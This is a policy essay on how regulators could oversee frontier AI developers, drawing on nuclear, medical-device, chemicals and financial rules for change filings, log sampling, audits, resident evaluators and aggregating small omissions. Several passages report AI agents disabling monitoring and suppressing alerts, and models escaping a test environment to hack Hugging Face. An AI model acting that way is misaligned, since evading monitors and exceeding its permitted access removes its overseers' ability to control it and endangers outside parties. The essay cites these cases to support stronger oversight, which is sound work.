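Developers object that attackers will exploit the time approval takes. If researchers find a way past a model's safeguards, the developer should not have to wait for approval before closing the gap. The objection is sound, and it also applies to parts of the FDA's system. Under the 2017 guidance, a change intended to significantly reduce a known risk would probably need a new 510(k), just like a change that might increase it.

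The nuclear rule mostly avoids the problem because its questions about the frequency and consequences of accidents cover only increases. An operator that makes an accident less likely answers no to them, and needs an amendment only if the improvement creates a new danger or breaches a limit. Anthropic's new classifier would have passed the same test, because its extra false alarms inconvenienced programmers but were not a hazard.

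The FDA has also made exceptions. Its 2016 draft of the software guidance treated updates that only strengthen cybersecurity as minor changes that typically need no new 510(k), RAPS reported. Whether a change falls into this category is the first question in the draft's flowchart, according to MPO's *Regulatory Perspectives*. Makers of the riskiest devices can make certain safety improvements, including stronger warnings and additional quality checks, before the FDA approves them. They must label the submission plainly, explain the basis for the change, state when it takes effect and wait for the FDA to acknowledge that it qualifies.

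An AI licence could similarly let a developer release a fix immediately if it only tightened a safeguard, but require the developer to notify the Office the same day. An automatic receipt would replace the FDA's acknowledgement, because even a day's wait may be too long during an attack. The Office could then examine the fix and order the developer to reverse it. A fix that also added a capability or loosened another safeguard would not qualify.

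Fixes still need that later examination because they can create new problems. Boeing expanded MCAS to improve the aircraft's handling at low speed, and everyone involved could have described the change as an improvement. A new AI filter can block the reported attack but open another route for attack, or interfere with a monitoring program that depends on receiving the same requests.

The fast lane does not help a developer that wants to release a new tool or a more capable model, and requiring approval for these releases will cause real delay. A 180-day review would be out of proportion in an industry where OpenAI took GPT-5.6 from limited preview to general release in 13 days. Most such changes would be better handled under a rule like the FDA's 30-day notice, which would let the developer proceed when the period ends unless the Office has objected. A short-staffed Office would let some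 bad changes through this way. Developers should need explicit approval to release weights, because nobody can undo that release.

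## How regulators check that filings are current and complete

An official can find some errors by reading a filing closely, such as two test scores that contradict each other or a safeguard that appears in the March version but not in the May one. But a filing that leaves out a new browsing tool looks the same as one from a company that never added one. To find omissions, the official has to start with the developer's internal records, such as change logs, test results and engineers' incident tickets, and with the staff who wrote them, and then check whether each important fact appears in the filing.

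For years, regulators of nuclear plants and chemicals left most of this to the companies. Both later found many filings out of date.

### What inspectors found at Millstone

From October 1995 to the end of 1996, NRC inspectors compared the three-reactor Millstone nuclear station in Waterford, Connecticut, with its safety analysis report and design documents. According to the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1997), the operator had changed equipment without properly assessing the consequences and had failed to update the safety report afterward. Some safety equipment had been inoperable or degraded for long periods.

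One fault dated from 1978. The operator refitted the spent fuel pool at Unit 1 that year and again in 1988, and both times the design called for half-inch holes in the pipe that returned water to the pool. Such holes stop a pool from siphoning itself out through a broken pipe. The work instructions left them out, and Unit 1 ran without them until the operator's staff noticed in August 1995. Reading the documents would not have revealed the fault, because the design was correct and the pipe did not match it.

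Millstone's own auditors had generally been good at finding weaknesses, but managers often responded slowly or incompletely. Some employees who raised concerns suffered discrimination, for which the NRC had penalised the company three times since 1993. Although the violations had not harmed the public, the NRC kept all three reactors shut until the operator could show that its programmes worked, and proposed a $2.1 million penalty.

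Findings at Unit 1 had already led the NRC to ask in March 1996 about similar problems at the other two units and at Haddam Neck, another Connecticut plant. On 9 October, the NRC (1996) announced letters to commercial nuclear plants across the country. One of them, *Request for Information Pursuant to 10 CFR 50.54(f)* (1996), gave the operator 120 days to reply under oath. The operator had to describe how it controlled design changes, explain why it believed its equipment and procedures matched the design, and assess how well its checks worked. The NRC estimated that each reply would take 400 hours.

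The same letter describes how the NRC had earlier reduced its checks. Its inspectors had found poor design records at several plants in the 1980s, and in 1993 it drafted a letter asking operators to describe their improvement programmes voluntarily. Almost every commenter called the draft unnecessary, and the NRC dropped it. The NRC also cut back its specialist design inspections, partly because of concerns raised in a survey about the burden on operators and partly because the industry was working on the problem itself. By 1996 it had concluded that the industry's voluntary efforts "have not been effective in all cases".

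### Chemical registrations that nobody updated

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, requires companies that make or import substances to register them with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The registration dossier describes a substance's hazards and uses, and companies must update it "without undue delay" when they have relevant new information. The law did not define "undue delay" for more than a decade.

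ECHA held more than 90,000 dossiers by February 2019. *Registration-dossiers* (Cornu, 2019), a presentation by an ECHA official, reported that companies had never updated 67% of them, or 45% of those more than four years old. Most updates followed a request or a letter campaign from ECHA, and few companies updated unprompted. In a survey, 85% of companies knew how to update a dossier, but only 55% had discussed how they would handle future updates.

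These figures don't prove that 67% of dossiers were wrong, because some substances and their uses had probably not changed. A finding from the same year is better evidence of breaches. The Food Packaging Forum reports that ECHA later cited it as showing that 55% of companies had no system for keeping dossiers current and 18% had broken the duty to update. The EEB (2019), a federation of environmental groups, blamed weak incentives, including a lack of regulatory action and the low chance that anyone would evaluate a given dossier.

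The EU responded by setting deadlines in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/1435* (2020), in force since December 2020. Companies have three months to report a change in a substance's composition, six months to report new knowledge of its risks, and 12 months to revise the chemical safety report. These are upper limits, and a company that exceeds one is automatically late. The six-month period starts when the company becomes aware of the new knowledge or "may reasonably be expected to have become aware" of it, so a company can't gain time by leaving a study unread. Companies must also keep track of relevant information.

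It is hard to tell how much the deadlines helped. ECHA received 45,189 updates between 2021 and 2025, according to CIRS Group, a consultancy. That is about 9,000 a year, or roughly one for every ten dossiers that existed in 2019. But the total doesn't distinguish spontaneous updates from those ECHA demanded, and nobody knows how many events should have led to an update. According to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026), ECHA still listed a lack of timely updates among the law's problems in June 2026.

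A deadline makes it easier to prove that a company was late, but officials first have to discover that something changed. ECHA and national inspectors have started looking for missed updates, beginning with the most hazardous substances. According to APA Engineering, a company that stops making or importing a chemical on the EU's Authorisation List must update its registration within three months, and ECHA will contact affected companies to remind them. This works because stopping production is a definite event that officials can learn about from other sources.

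### Sampling a developer's change log

The nuclear industry had a method for finding drift in 1996. The Nuclear Energy Institute, its trade association, drafted a guideline for operators to check their own plants, and the NRC attached it to the October letters. An operator would take three samples:

- **Statements in the safety report.** Staff would pick out claims about test frequencies, equipment settings and operating limits, and compare them with what people in the plant actually did.
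- **Completed changes.** They would take three unrelated examples of each type of change and see whether the report reflected them.
- **Informal practice.** They would look through workarounds, standing orders, old temporary alterations and machines that operators ran by hand because the automatic mode didn't work well.

All three checks would suit an AI developer. If a company states in a filing that a program monitors every session of its internal AI agents, an inspector can choose some sessions and ask for their monitoring records. The inspector can also check whether entries from the change log appear in the filings. Informal practice at an AI company might include a filter that engineers switched off temporarily for one large customer and never switched back on.

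The change log is especially important for changes that developers must record but need not file, since officials would otherwise never see them. The log may have thousands of entries, but an inspector can check a random sample instead of reading them all. Suppose 5% of the entries describe changes that the developer should have filed but didn't. The chance that a random sample of 20 entries includes at least one of these omissions is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With a sample of 59, the chance is about 95%.

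| Share of entries wrongly left unfiled | Chance of finding at least one in 20 entries | Chance in 59 entries | Entries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 95% | 59 |
| 2% | 33% | 70% | 149 |
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 299 |

A small office can check a sample of log entries, but a clean result does not rule out serious omissions. If the inspector checks 59 entries and finds nothing wrong, the share of omissions is probably below 5%, which could still mean almost 200 in a log of 4,000 entries. A single serious omission in that log would have only a 1.5% chance of appearing in the sample. The inspector should therefore read every entry about filters, new tools and access to model weights, and sample the rest.

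The calculation also assumes that the inspector recognises every omission they see. Log entries are terse, and "adjust router threshold" could describe a trivial change or a much weaker filter. An inspector who recognises only half of the omissions needs to check 119 entries instead of 59 for the same 95% chance. The inspector, not the developer, must also choose the entries, and should do so after the developer has handed over a fixed copy of the log.

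Sampling a log can't reveal changes that were never recorded. This problem takes an unusual form at AI developers, because the systems being supervised may be able to interfere with the records. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Inspectors should therefore also start from the running system and check that the log records each tool, permission and filter setting. The log should be kept on a system that the agents can't write to.

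### What a signature adds

The October 1996 letters required a sworn reply, and AI regulators could similarly require an officer to attest that the filings are complete. An attestation takes little effort and gives one person a strong reason to ask questions before signing. But the officer knows only what colleagues pass on. For 17 years no one at Millstone reported the missing holes, so an executive there could have sworn in good faith that the fuel pool matched its design.

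An attestation is more useful when it includes reasons, as the NRC requests. A developer's officer could be required to state which logs staff searched, which teams they asked, what period they covered and what they found. An inspector could then check the attestation by repeating the search, which a bare statement that "the filings are complete in all material respects" would not allow.

Some statements can be checked only by directly testing the system, however carefully the officer questions staff. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation escaped from a testing environment that was supposed to be isolated, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a letter to OpenAI that August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote that the company had failed to confirm that the environment was isolated. An outside team trying to break out might have shown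 that it wasn't, even if everyone at the company had sincerely attested that it was.

### Yearly audits and licensed verifiers

Illinois will require each large frontier developer to retain an independent auditor for yearly audits beginning in 2028, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's summary. The auditor reports whether the developer has complied with the law's section on frontier AI frameworks, recommends improvements and assesses internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework.

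This audit could find that a developer promised to test every new model but skipped one. It is less suited to finding outdated transparency reports or unreported incidents, because other sections of the law cover those. If the framework contains a procedure for keeping reports current, the auditor can check that procedure, so regulators have a good reason to insist that frameworks include one.

State officials may also see less than the auditor did. The developer decides what to redact, then publishes the redacted report and sends it to the attorney general and the emergency management agency. DLA Piper found no provision that explicitly lets any state body obtain the full version, though the developer must keep it while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. For example, the developer could redact, on security grounds, an auditor's finding that a monitoring program skips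 long sessions, and the finding would be missing from the state's copy.

The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, includes a similar yearly audit for large developers. The U.S. House text gives the auditor access to unredacted documents, records, staff and systems, but lets the developer restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions are understandable for material that would help an attacker, but they make it hard for an auditor to prove a year later which 59 log entries it examined. The developer could keep a sealed copy of the sample for officials.

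The bill isn't clear about whether the government would receive an unredacted audit report. One paragraph requires the developer to send the Under Secretary a redacted report, while the general rule on redactions requires it to send an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. The drafters should make clear that the general rule applies to audit reports.

Very large developers would have to retain independent verifiers licensed by the Under Secretary. The yearly auditor checks whether a company followed its framework, while the verifier would assess whether the framework, the monitoring and the safeguards are good enough, including for models that only the company's staff use. The verifier would work continuously and report at least every six months.

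Several details of this scheme would help officials find omissions:

- The verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes to a draft that officials had never seen.
- A lead partner would certify that the report "does not omit any material information".
- The report would have to describe any material limit on the verifier's access. If a company refused to hand over its incident tickets, the Under Secretary would know what to ask for.

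However, the verifier can demand only what is "reasonably necessary" for its work, and a company could argue for weeks about whether internal chat messages qualify. Disclosing the company's refusal also achieves little unless the Commerce Department acts on it. Managers at Millstone received accurate audit findings but failed to act on them.

### Independence and the shortage of auditors

A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. The bill addresses the most blatant conflicts of interest by barring the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and barring fees that depend on the yearly audit's results. Would-be verifiers must demonstrate their independence from the AI industry and disclose their funding sources. But an auditor may still soften a finding in the hope of winning next year's contract. It would be safer for the regulator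 to assign auditors from an approved list and collect the fee from the developer, much as New York will charge developers for its office's costs.

Strict independence rules make qualified auditors harder to find. Someone who can tell from a log that a "router threshold" matters has quite possibly worked for an AI company and may still own shares in it. Excluding all such people would leave auditors who are independent but easy to mislead. A regulator could instead require them to sell their shares and bar them for some years from auditing a former employer.

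The FRONTIER Act seems to allow for a shortage of verifiers. The duty to hire a verifier begins one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one "with capacity to accept an engagement". As written, licensing a single small firm with room for one client would start that year for every very large developer. Verifiers may also subcontract work to specialists but remain responsible for it.

Another provision could discourage firms from entering the market. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified failed to achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer didn't carry out. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report every weakness they see. It could also close a careful firm over a danger that nobody could have detected, and insurers may not want to cover that risk.

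Regulators could make better use of scarce technical experts by dividing the work between them and ordinary auditors. Auditors already know how to draw a random sample and trace each item through a company's records, so they could do most of the comparison between log and filing and pass on the entries they don't understand. The experts would then spend their time on technical judgements, such as whether a changed filter makes a weapons request more likely to succeed.

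### Evaluators who stay

An evaluator based at the company can watch decisions as they happen instead of reconstructing them months later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would place evaluators inside frontier laboratories, in addition to mandatory risk assessments and outside testing. For disclosure, the main benefit would be speed, because an evaluator who attends the meeting where engineers decide to switch on a browsing tool can check that afternoon whether anyone has notified the regulator.

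The NRC already stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and their record is mixed. Millstone had resident inspectors, but the plant still drifted from its safety report over many years. Residents took part in the 1995 and 1996 inspections, but so did regional staff and a special headquarters team that focused on engineering and on how the company fixed problems. A resident who spends every day on current operations may have little time to check a pipe installed in 1978.

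Residents can also come to see things as their hosts do, because they eat in the same canteen and depend on the same engineers for explanations. Regular rotation would help, as would occasional visits by a team that has never met the staff. At an AI company, residents would also need their own read-only access to change logs and monitoring records, because the company can easily hold important discussions in channels they haven't been invited to.

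### Checking filings against other records

Regulators can find gaps in a company's filings by comparing them with what the company tells others. Chemical inspectors already do this. ECHA's 2019 enforcement project involved customs authorities, which record what a company imports whether or not it has registered the substance. CIRS Group reported that inspectors in the 2021 to 2025 enforcement projects found that 32% of imported mixtures did not comply with registration duties.

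Regulators can compare an AI developer's filings with its cloud and electricity bills, which show how much computing power it uses. If a bill doubles in a quarter when the developer reported no further training and no wider internal use, the regulator should ask why. There may be an innocent explanation, because serving more customers also takes computing power, so the total can't identify a training run by itself. Records of individual jobs would be much more informative, but only the developer or its cloud provider has them.

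Records published for customers are better for finding new features. A company that adds a tool usually announces it in release notes, changes its price list and updates its developer documentation. A regulator's software could collect these pages every day and compare them with the filings. It would find the browsing tool within hours but miss anything the company does only internally.

Securities filings show what a company tells investors about its risks, spending and legal troubles. In the Cruise case, a court compared public statements with the regulatory record. A regulator can do the reverse and check a company's regulatory filings against its securities filings. Warnings to investors tend to be broad, however, and a company can write that safeguards "may fail" without disclosing that one already has. Federal officials would need some of the accounts anyway to apply the FRONTIER Act's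 revenue and spending thresholds.

States can also compare what a developer tells each of them. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, pointed out that an existing platform for financial regulators could give states a secure channel for confidential AI safety reports. New York's AI office is part of its financial regulator, so the idea fits its institutions well. Sharing would quickly expose a developer that reported an incident to Illinois but not to New York, though it couldn't reveal a fact the developer left out everywhere. A shared store of safety reports would also be a more valuable target for hackers than any single state's files.

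### Staff who speak to outsiders

Employees often know about an omission before any auditor arrives. Illinois copied California's whistleblower protections into its law, but New York's RAISE Act has none, according to DLA Piper. An engineer who wants to report an incorrect filing to New York's office would have to look for protection in another law.

The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report critical safety incidents confidentially. The Under Secretary "shall" review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. Officials looking for omissions would do better to reverse those priorities, because a developer that hides an incident won't report it.

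Staff also need to be able to talk to outside evaluators, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how uncertain their freedom to do so can be. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with the outside evaluator METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. These accounts come from the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

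The three researchers also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company may legitimately discipline someone for mishandling secrets, even if that person shared them with a trusted evaluator.

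The dispute matters to a regulator whichever account is correct. An employee who reads about it may send every question from an evaluator to the legal department, and the evaluator will then hear only what the company has approved. The bill's right of access to "personnel" would then achieve little. A licence should name evaluators with whom staff may speak without a manager present, and bar retaliation for truthful answers about safety. In return, the evaluators would have to keep the company's information confidential. The company could still punish an employee who sent the same material to a competitor.

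In October 1996 the NRC similarly ordered the operator of the Millstone nuclear plant to produce a plan for handling employees' safety concerns without retaliation, and to hire an independent third party to oversee it. The operator had to do both before the reactors could restart.

### Watchdogs and the OpenAI complaint

Outside groups can check published filings against each other, and one of them made the first prominent accusation under California's SB 53. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required special safeguards against deceptive or uncontrolled behaviour at that level, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s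 new AI safety law*).

OpenAI denied any violation. It argued that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it had relied on indirect tests and expert judgement. It had explained its interpretation in the safety report released with the model.

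Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, thought the wording was clear and objected that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The objection about updating is persuasive even if OpenAI's reading is right. A company that knows its framework is ambiguous should correct it, so that readers don't have to find the missing condition in a report on one model.

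The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Press accounts describe the group's public allegation but no formal complaint to the state. The group repeated its February allegation in July, after the Hugging Face hack, in which OpenAI's models reportedly operated independently for days. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, reported no ruling on the allegation. The hack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, so it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy.

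Watchdogs are useful because they compare documents that a small state office may not have time to review. The Midas Project needed only the framework, the safety report and public test results. It couldn't see which safeguards OpenAI had installed, because outsiders can learn that only with the company's cooperation or through a legal demand.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made such a demand in October 2026 by serving OpenAI with an investigative subpoena over the hack. He sued the company on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance, alleging among other things that it had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reported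 that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing.

SB 53 defines an incident narrowly, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report most of those cases when they happened. Bonta alleges that the full extent of the violations is still unknown because the company has not been transparent. OpenAI replied that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the hack, and that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem. No court has ruled on the claims.

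## How regulators judge many small omissions together

An inspector who samples a developer's change log may find a dozen facts that should have been in the filings, none of which would have changed the regulator's decision on its own. Whether they are material together depends on how the regulator combines them. Older regimes add up the errors, measure how far a product has moved from its approved baseline, group incidents by cause and time, or treat the pattern as evidence about the company. These methods can lead to different conclusions from the same facts, so a licence needs to specify which method applies to each kind of omission.

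### Adding up the errors

Accountants have the most detailed rules, because almost every large company's accounts contain small mistakes. In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rejected many companies' and auditors' assumption that an error below 5% was immaterial. The bulletin gives the staff's interpretation of the law and isn't a formal rule.

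In the SEC staff's main example, a company's errors together overstate its net income by 4%, and no single item is wrong by more than 5%. The company and its auditor conclude that the accounts are acceptable. The staff did not object to starting with a 5% threshold, but thought the analysis had to go beyond the size of an error. An error is material if a reasonable person would probably consider it important. A small error can meet that test if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a missed forecast or triggers a manager's bonus.

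A one-point fall in a filter's block rate is small, but it matters a great deal if it takes the filter below the minimum in the licence filing.

Under the bulletin, companies should judge each error alone before combining it with others. If a company materially overstates its revenue and overstates its expenses by the same amount, its profit is correct, but its accounts are still misleading because investors also rely on the revenue figure. Errors that are immaterial alone can partly offset each other in a total, though the staff advised particular care when one is an estimate and the other can be measured precisely.

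An AI developer might report that its filters block 95% of requests about biological weapons and 95% of requests for help with cyberattacks, when the true figures are 91% and 99%. The average is right, but a regulator shouldn't let the two errors cancel out, because extra protection against cyberattacks does nothing to stop a biological attack.

Errors also build up over time. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) describes a company that records $20 too much expense every year for five years, so that its balance sheet shows $100 of debts it doesn't owe. Companies measured such errors in two ways. The "rollover" method counts only the current year's $20, and the "iron curtain" method counts the full $100 on the year-end balance sheet.

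| Error | Rollover | Iron curtain |
|---|---|---|
| $20 too much expense in each of five years | $20 | $100 |
| $110 of this year's revenue recorded last year, and $50 of next year's recorded this year | $60 | $50 |

The rollover method lets an error on the balance sheet grow for years. The SEC staff knew of companies that had waited until correcting the error would distort a year's profit, and then argued that they should never correct it.

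The iron curtain method misses a different kind of error. If the company removes the whole $100 in the fifth year, its balance sheet is right, but $80 of the correction belongs to earlier years and distorts the fifth year's profit. The staff therefore told companies to use both methods and to adjust their accounts if either result was material. If the correction would materially distort the current year, the company must correct the earlier years' figures, though it can wait until it next publishes them.

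Both weaknesses can appear in AI filings. Suppose a filing states that a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, and each monthly update then lowers that rate by 0.2 percentage points. Each change is small compared with the previous month, but after five months the filter blocks only 98%, and twice as many dangerous requests get through as the filing implied.

If the rate falls to 95% in April and the developer restores it to 99% in June, a comparison in July will show no difference from the filing, even though the filing was false for weeks. A regulator needs to know both the system's current distance from the filing and its greatest distance since the last review.

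### Measuring the distance from the approved baseline

The FDA deals with gradual change by fixing the point of comparison. Under its nonbinding guidance *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), the manufacturer of a medical device compares each modified version with the "original device", normally the one in its most recently cleared 510(k). The manufacturer can make several changes without filing anything, but it should submit a new 510(k) once the changes together could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The comparison resets only when a new 510(k) is cleared, not when the manufacturer records a change in its files.

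For example, a licence filing might state that a developer's AI agents work for up to one hour without human direction. If the developer adds 15 minutes every month, no increase exceeds 25%, but after eight months the agents work alone for up to three hours. Under the FDA's approach, the developer would compare those three hours with the one hour stated in the filing.

When a device maker plans several changes at once, the FDA wants it to assess each one separately and all of them together. A new 510(k) should also describe earlier changes that were too small to require a filing, if the original filing would have covered the same subject. For example, it should mention a new warning on the label but not a different resistor on a circuit board. An AI regulator could use this test to learn about all the relevant changes at each review without asking for the whole change log.

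With permission, British insurers can use their own mathematical models to calculate how much capital they must hold. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks and insurers, lets them make minor changes to these models without approval but requires a quarterly summary of all changes. A change that lowers the capital requirement saves an insurer money, so insurers have a financial reason to split a large change into minor ones. An earlier PRA statement on applications for major changes explains that minor changes can add up to a major one, and the insurer must then apply for approval.

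Each insurer sets its own thresholds in a policy that forms part of its permission, and has to justify them to the PRA. According to the PRA, the better policies specify how the effects of minor changes accumulate, over what period, and at what point the total becomes major. Most insurers use a percentage change in their total capital requirement. The PRA considers it better to add limits for individual risks as well. It also wants some changes, such as a fundamentally new method for a particular risk, to count as major whatever their effect on the total.

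The PRA's *Internal model change policy* suggests that the count can return to zero either at the end of a yearly cycle or when the PRA receives an application for a major change that it later approves.

Because the total resets each year, small changes can add up to a major one without approval. Suppose an insurer's policy treats a 5% cut in its capital requirement as major, and the insurer makes changes that each cut it by 1.5%. Three of them reduce the requirement by 4.4%, and a fourth would take the total to 5.9% and require approval. But if the year ends after the third, the insurer can make three more. After three years, it could lower its requirement by almost 13% without asking for approval.

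The PRA has a separate check that could catch this, which it calls monitoring "model drift". In 2016 it planned to compare each model's result with other measures, such as the insurer's premiums and a standard formula. It would calculate the starting ratios when it approved the model, then monitor the capital requirement against those measures. It would reset the starting point after a change in the insurer's risks or a major model change materially altered the requirement. The PRA updated this approach in *Solvency II* (2025). A draft the PRA published in December 2024 described a broader set of tools, including analysis of the models' results and of the quarterly change reports.

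An AI regulator could do something similar by running a fixed set of tests when it grants the licence and repeating them later, whatever the developer's log shows. This would reveal drift even if the developer had added up its changes wrongly. The tests would have to stay secret, or the developer could train its models to pass them.

In EU banking law, Delegated Regulation 529/2014 also barred banks from dividing one material change to a credit risk model into several less important ones. A change needed approval if, for example, it reduced the group's risk-weighted credit exposures, which determine how much capital it needs, by 1.5% or more. It also needed approval if it reduced the risk-weighted exposures covered by that model by 15% or more.

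A ban on splitting up a change is harder to enforce than a rule on adding up changes. To prove a breach of the ban, the supervisor has to show that the pieces were one change, which usually means finding the plan that connected them. The adding-up rule requires no such proof, and it also covers an honest company whose teams each made a small change without knowing about the others. An AI licence should still include both rules, because the ban covers a company that deliberately spreads a change across a reset date.

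### Grouping incidents by cause and time

Incidents need a different method, because they are events and have no distance from a baseline. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks and other financial firms to report major IT incidents. Under Article 8(2) of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), smaller incidents count as one major incident if:

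- they have happened at least twice within six months;
- they have the same apparent root cause;
- together they meet the criteria for a major incident.

The European Commission reasoned that recurring incidents with a similar cause can point to significant weaknesses in how a firm manages risk. All but the smallest firms must look for such incidents every month. Under the EU's *Recurring ICT-related incidents* (2025), a firm reports them together and doesn't have to file a separate report for each one.

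Suppose a bank has a million customers who use its payment app, and the same faulty update process takes the app down three times between January and May. Each failure lasts 50 minutes and affects 40,000 people. No single failure reaches the threshold of two hours' downtime for a critical service or the threshold of 100,000 affected customers. Together they last two and a half hours and affect 120,000 customers, which exceeds both thresholds, so the bank must report a major incident. This assumes the 120,000 are different people. Article 8(2) doesn't specify whether a customer who loses access three times counts once or three times.

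The EU's *Recurring incidents* (2024), part of the cybersecurity rules for digital infrastructure such as cloud services and data centres, uses the same test of cause and time. Some of the companies that host frontier models are therefore likely to be subject to it already. But it also requires that the incidents together have caused the company a direct financial loss above a set limit, or be capable of causing one. If a model escaped from its testing environment five times, the escapes would count only if together they had caused a loss that large or could have done so.

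The word "apparent" lets a firm group incidents before it finishes investigating them. But the firm still chooses how to describe the cause, and that choice can determine which incidents are grouped. "Human error" would group almost every incident at an AI company, while "a missing check in version 4.2 of the router" would group hardly any. An AI regulator could avoid much of this problem by grouping incidents by which safeguard failed, since that is easier to establish than why it failed.

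The SEC proposed a broader rule for cyber incidents but later dropped it. The rule would have required a listed company to disclose a series of previously undisclosed incidents once management knew they had become material in the aggregate. The incidents would not have needed a common cause, and the proposal set no time limit.

Many companies objected to the rule, saying that they experienced too many minor events to report them all to senior managers and that keeping and analysing the data would cost too much. Others wanted to know which incidents to combine and over what period. One supporter still feared "overreporting to the point that it is meaningless for shareholders". Some commenters suggested limiting the rule to attacks by the same person or through the same vulnerability, and proposed periods of one or two years.

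The SEC (2023) dropped the proposal because of concerns that it was vague or hard to apply, and because companies might have needed extensive systems to track every immaterial event. But to stop companies from avoiding disclosure by treating connected attacks as separate, it expanded its definition of a cybersecurity incident to include "a series of related unauthorized occurrences". A company may now have to report many small attacks by one hacker, or by several hackers who exploit the same flaw, if their combined effect on the company is material.

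The SEC's rule has no fixed period, so it can cover a slow attack that lasts two years. The EU's six-month rule could miss such an attack if the steps were far apart, but it is much easier to apply. For AI incidents, six months would be a sensible start, with an exception for incidents that clearly belong to one continuing attack.

The SEC rule may not last, because a joint petition has asked the agency to rescind the requirement to report material cyber incidents promptly. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* (2025) includes letters from a bank, a manufacturers' association and consumer groups. The recent proposals listed in WilmerHale's *SEC Rulemaking Updates* (2026) concern other subjects, such as half-yearly reporting and climate disclosure.

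### Treating the pattern as evidence about the company

Omissions can also matter when they have no common cause and together pose very little risk. If five teams at a developer each forget to report one minor change, the changes may be harmless, but the company probably has no working process for identifying what it must report. The regulator then has reason to doubt even filings in which it has found no errors.

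Nuclear and financial regulators have both considered minor issues together. The NRC's 1995 enforcement policy let it combine several minor violations into one more serious problem if they had the same underlying cause or arose from the same weakness in a programme. The purpose was to make the operator address that cause instead of correcting each symptom separately. The FCA's guidance on the minimum conditions for authorisation recognises that a series of matters may be significant together even if none would cause serious concern alone.

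Deliberate errors deserve separate treatment. In the 1999 bulletin, the SEC staff warned companies not to assume that small intentional misstatements are immaterial. Managers who alter a figure on purpose presumably believe that investors would care about the difference. The staff distinguished these misstatements from insignificant errors that arise in the normal operation of ordinary systems. They also thought it would rarely be reasonable for a company to leave a known error uncorrected when fixing it would cost little. A developer that knows a block rate in its filing is wrong can usually correct it with one sentence.

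Regulators should check whether most of a company's omissions make its system look safer. Suppose an inspector finds 20 omissions, and 18 of them made the system look safer than it was. If each omission were equally likely to make the system look safer or riskier, the chance of 18 or more making it look safer would be about 1 in 5,000. This doesn't prove dishonesty, because even an honest company's omissions aren't equally likely to go either way. Developers spend most of their time adding capabilities, so the changes they forget to report will tend to be ones that add risk. Regulators can learn more by comparing the omissions with the changes the company did report. If it promptly reports improvements to its filters but keeps forgetting to report new tools, the regulator should ask who decides what to report.

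A judgement about a developer's competence or honesty affects the company much more than a corrected number does, so the regulator should let the developer respond before making one. The regulator should also assess competence and honesty separately, because poor logs may explain why five teams forgot to file something but not why a manager removed a known bypass from a draft.

### Why safety omissions can multiply

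The effects of safety omissions may multiply, whereas accounting errors simply add up. Suppose a developer fails to report ten changes, each of which raises the chance of a serious incident by 10%. If each increase applies to the original risk, the total is twice the risk the regulator approved. If each applies to the risk left by the change before it, the total is 1.1^10, or about 2.6 times the approved risk. Someone who judged the changes one at a time might have called every one immaterial.

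Small weaknesses in several safeguards can compound. An attacker may have to get past a filter on requests, a filter on answers and a monitoring program. If each fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the developer lets each one weaken until it fails 20% of the time, the combined failure rate rises to 0.8%, so doubling each safeguard's failure rate makes the whole system eight times as likely to fail.

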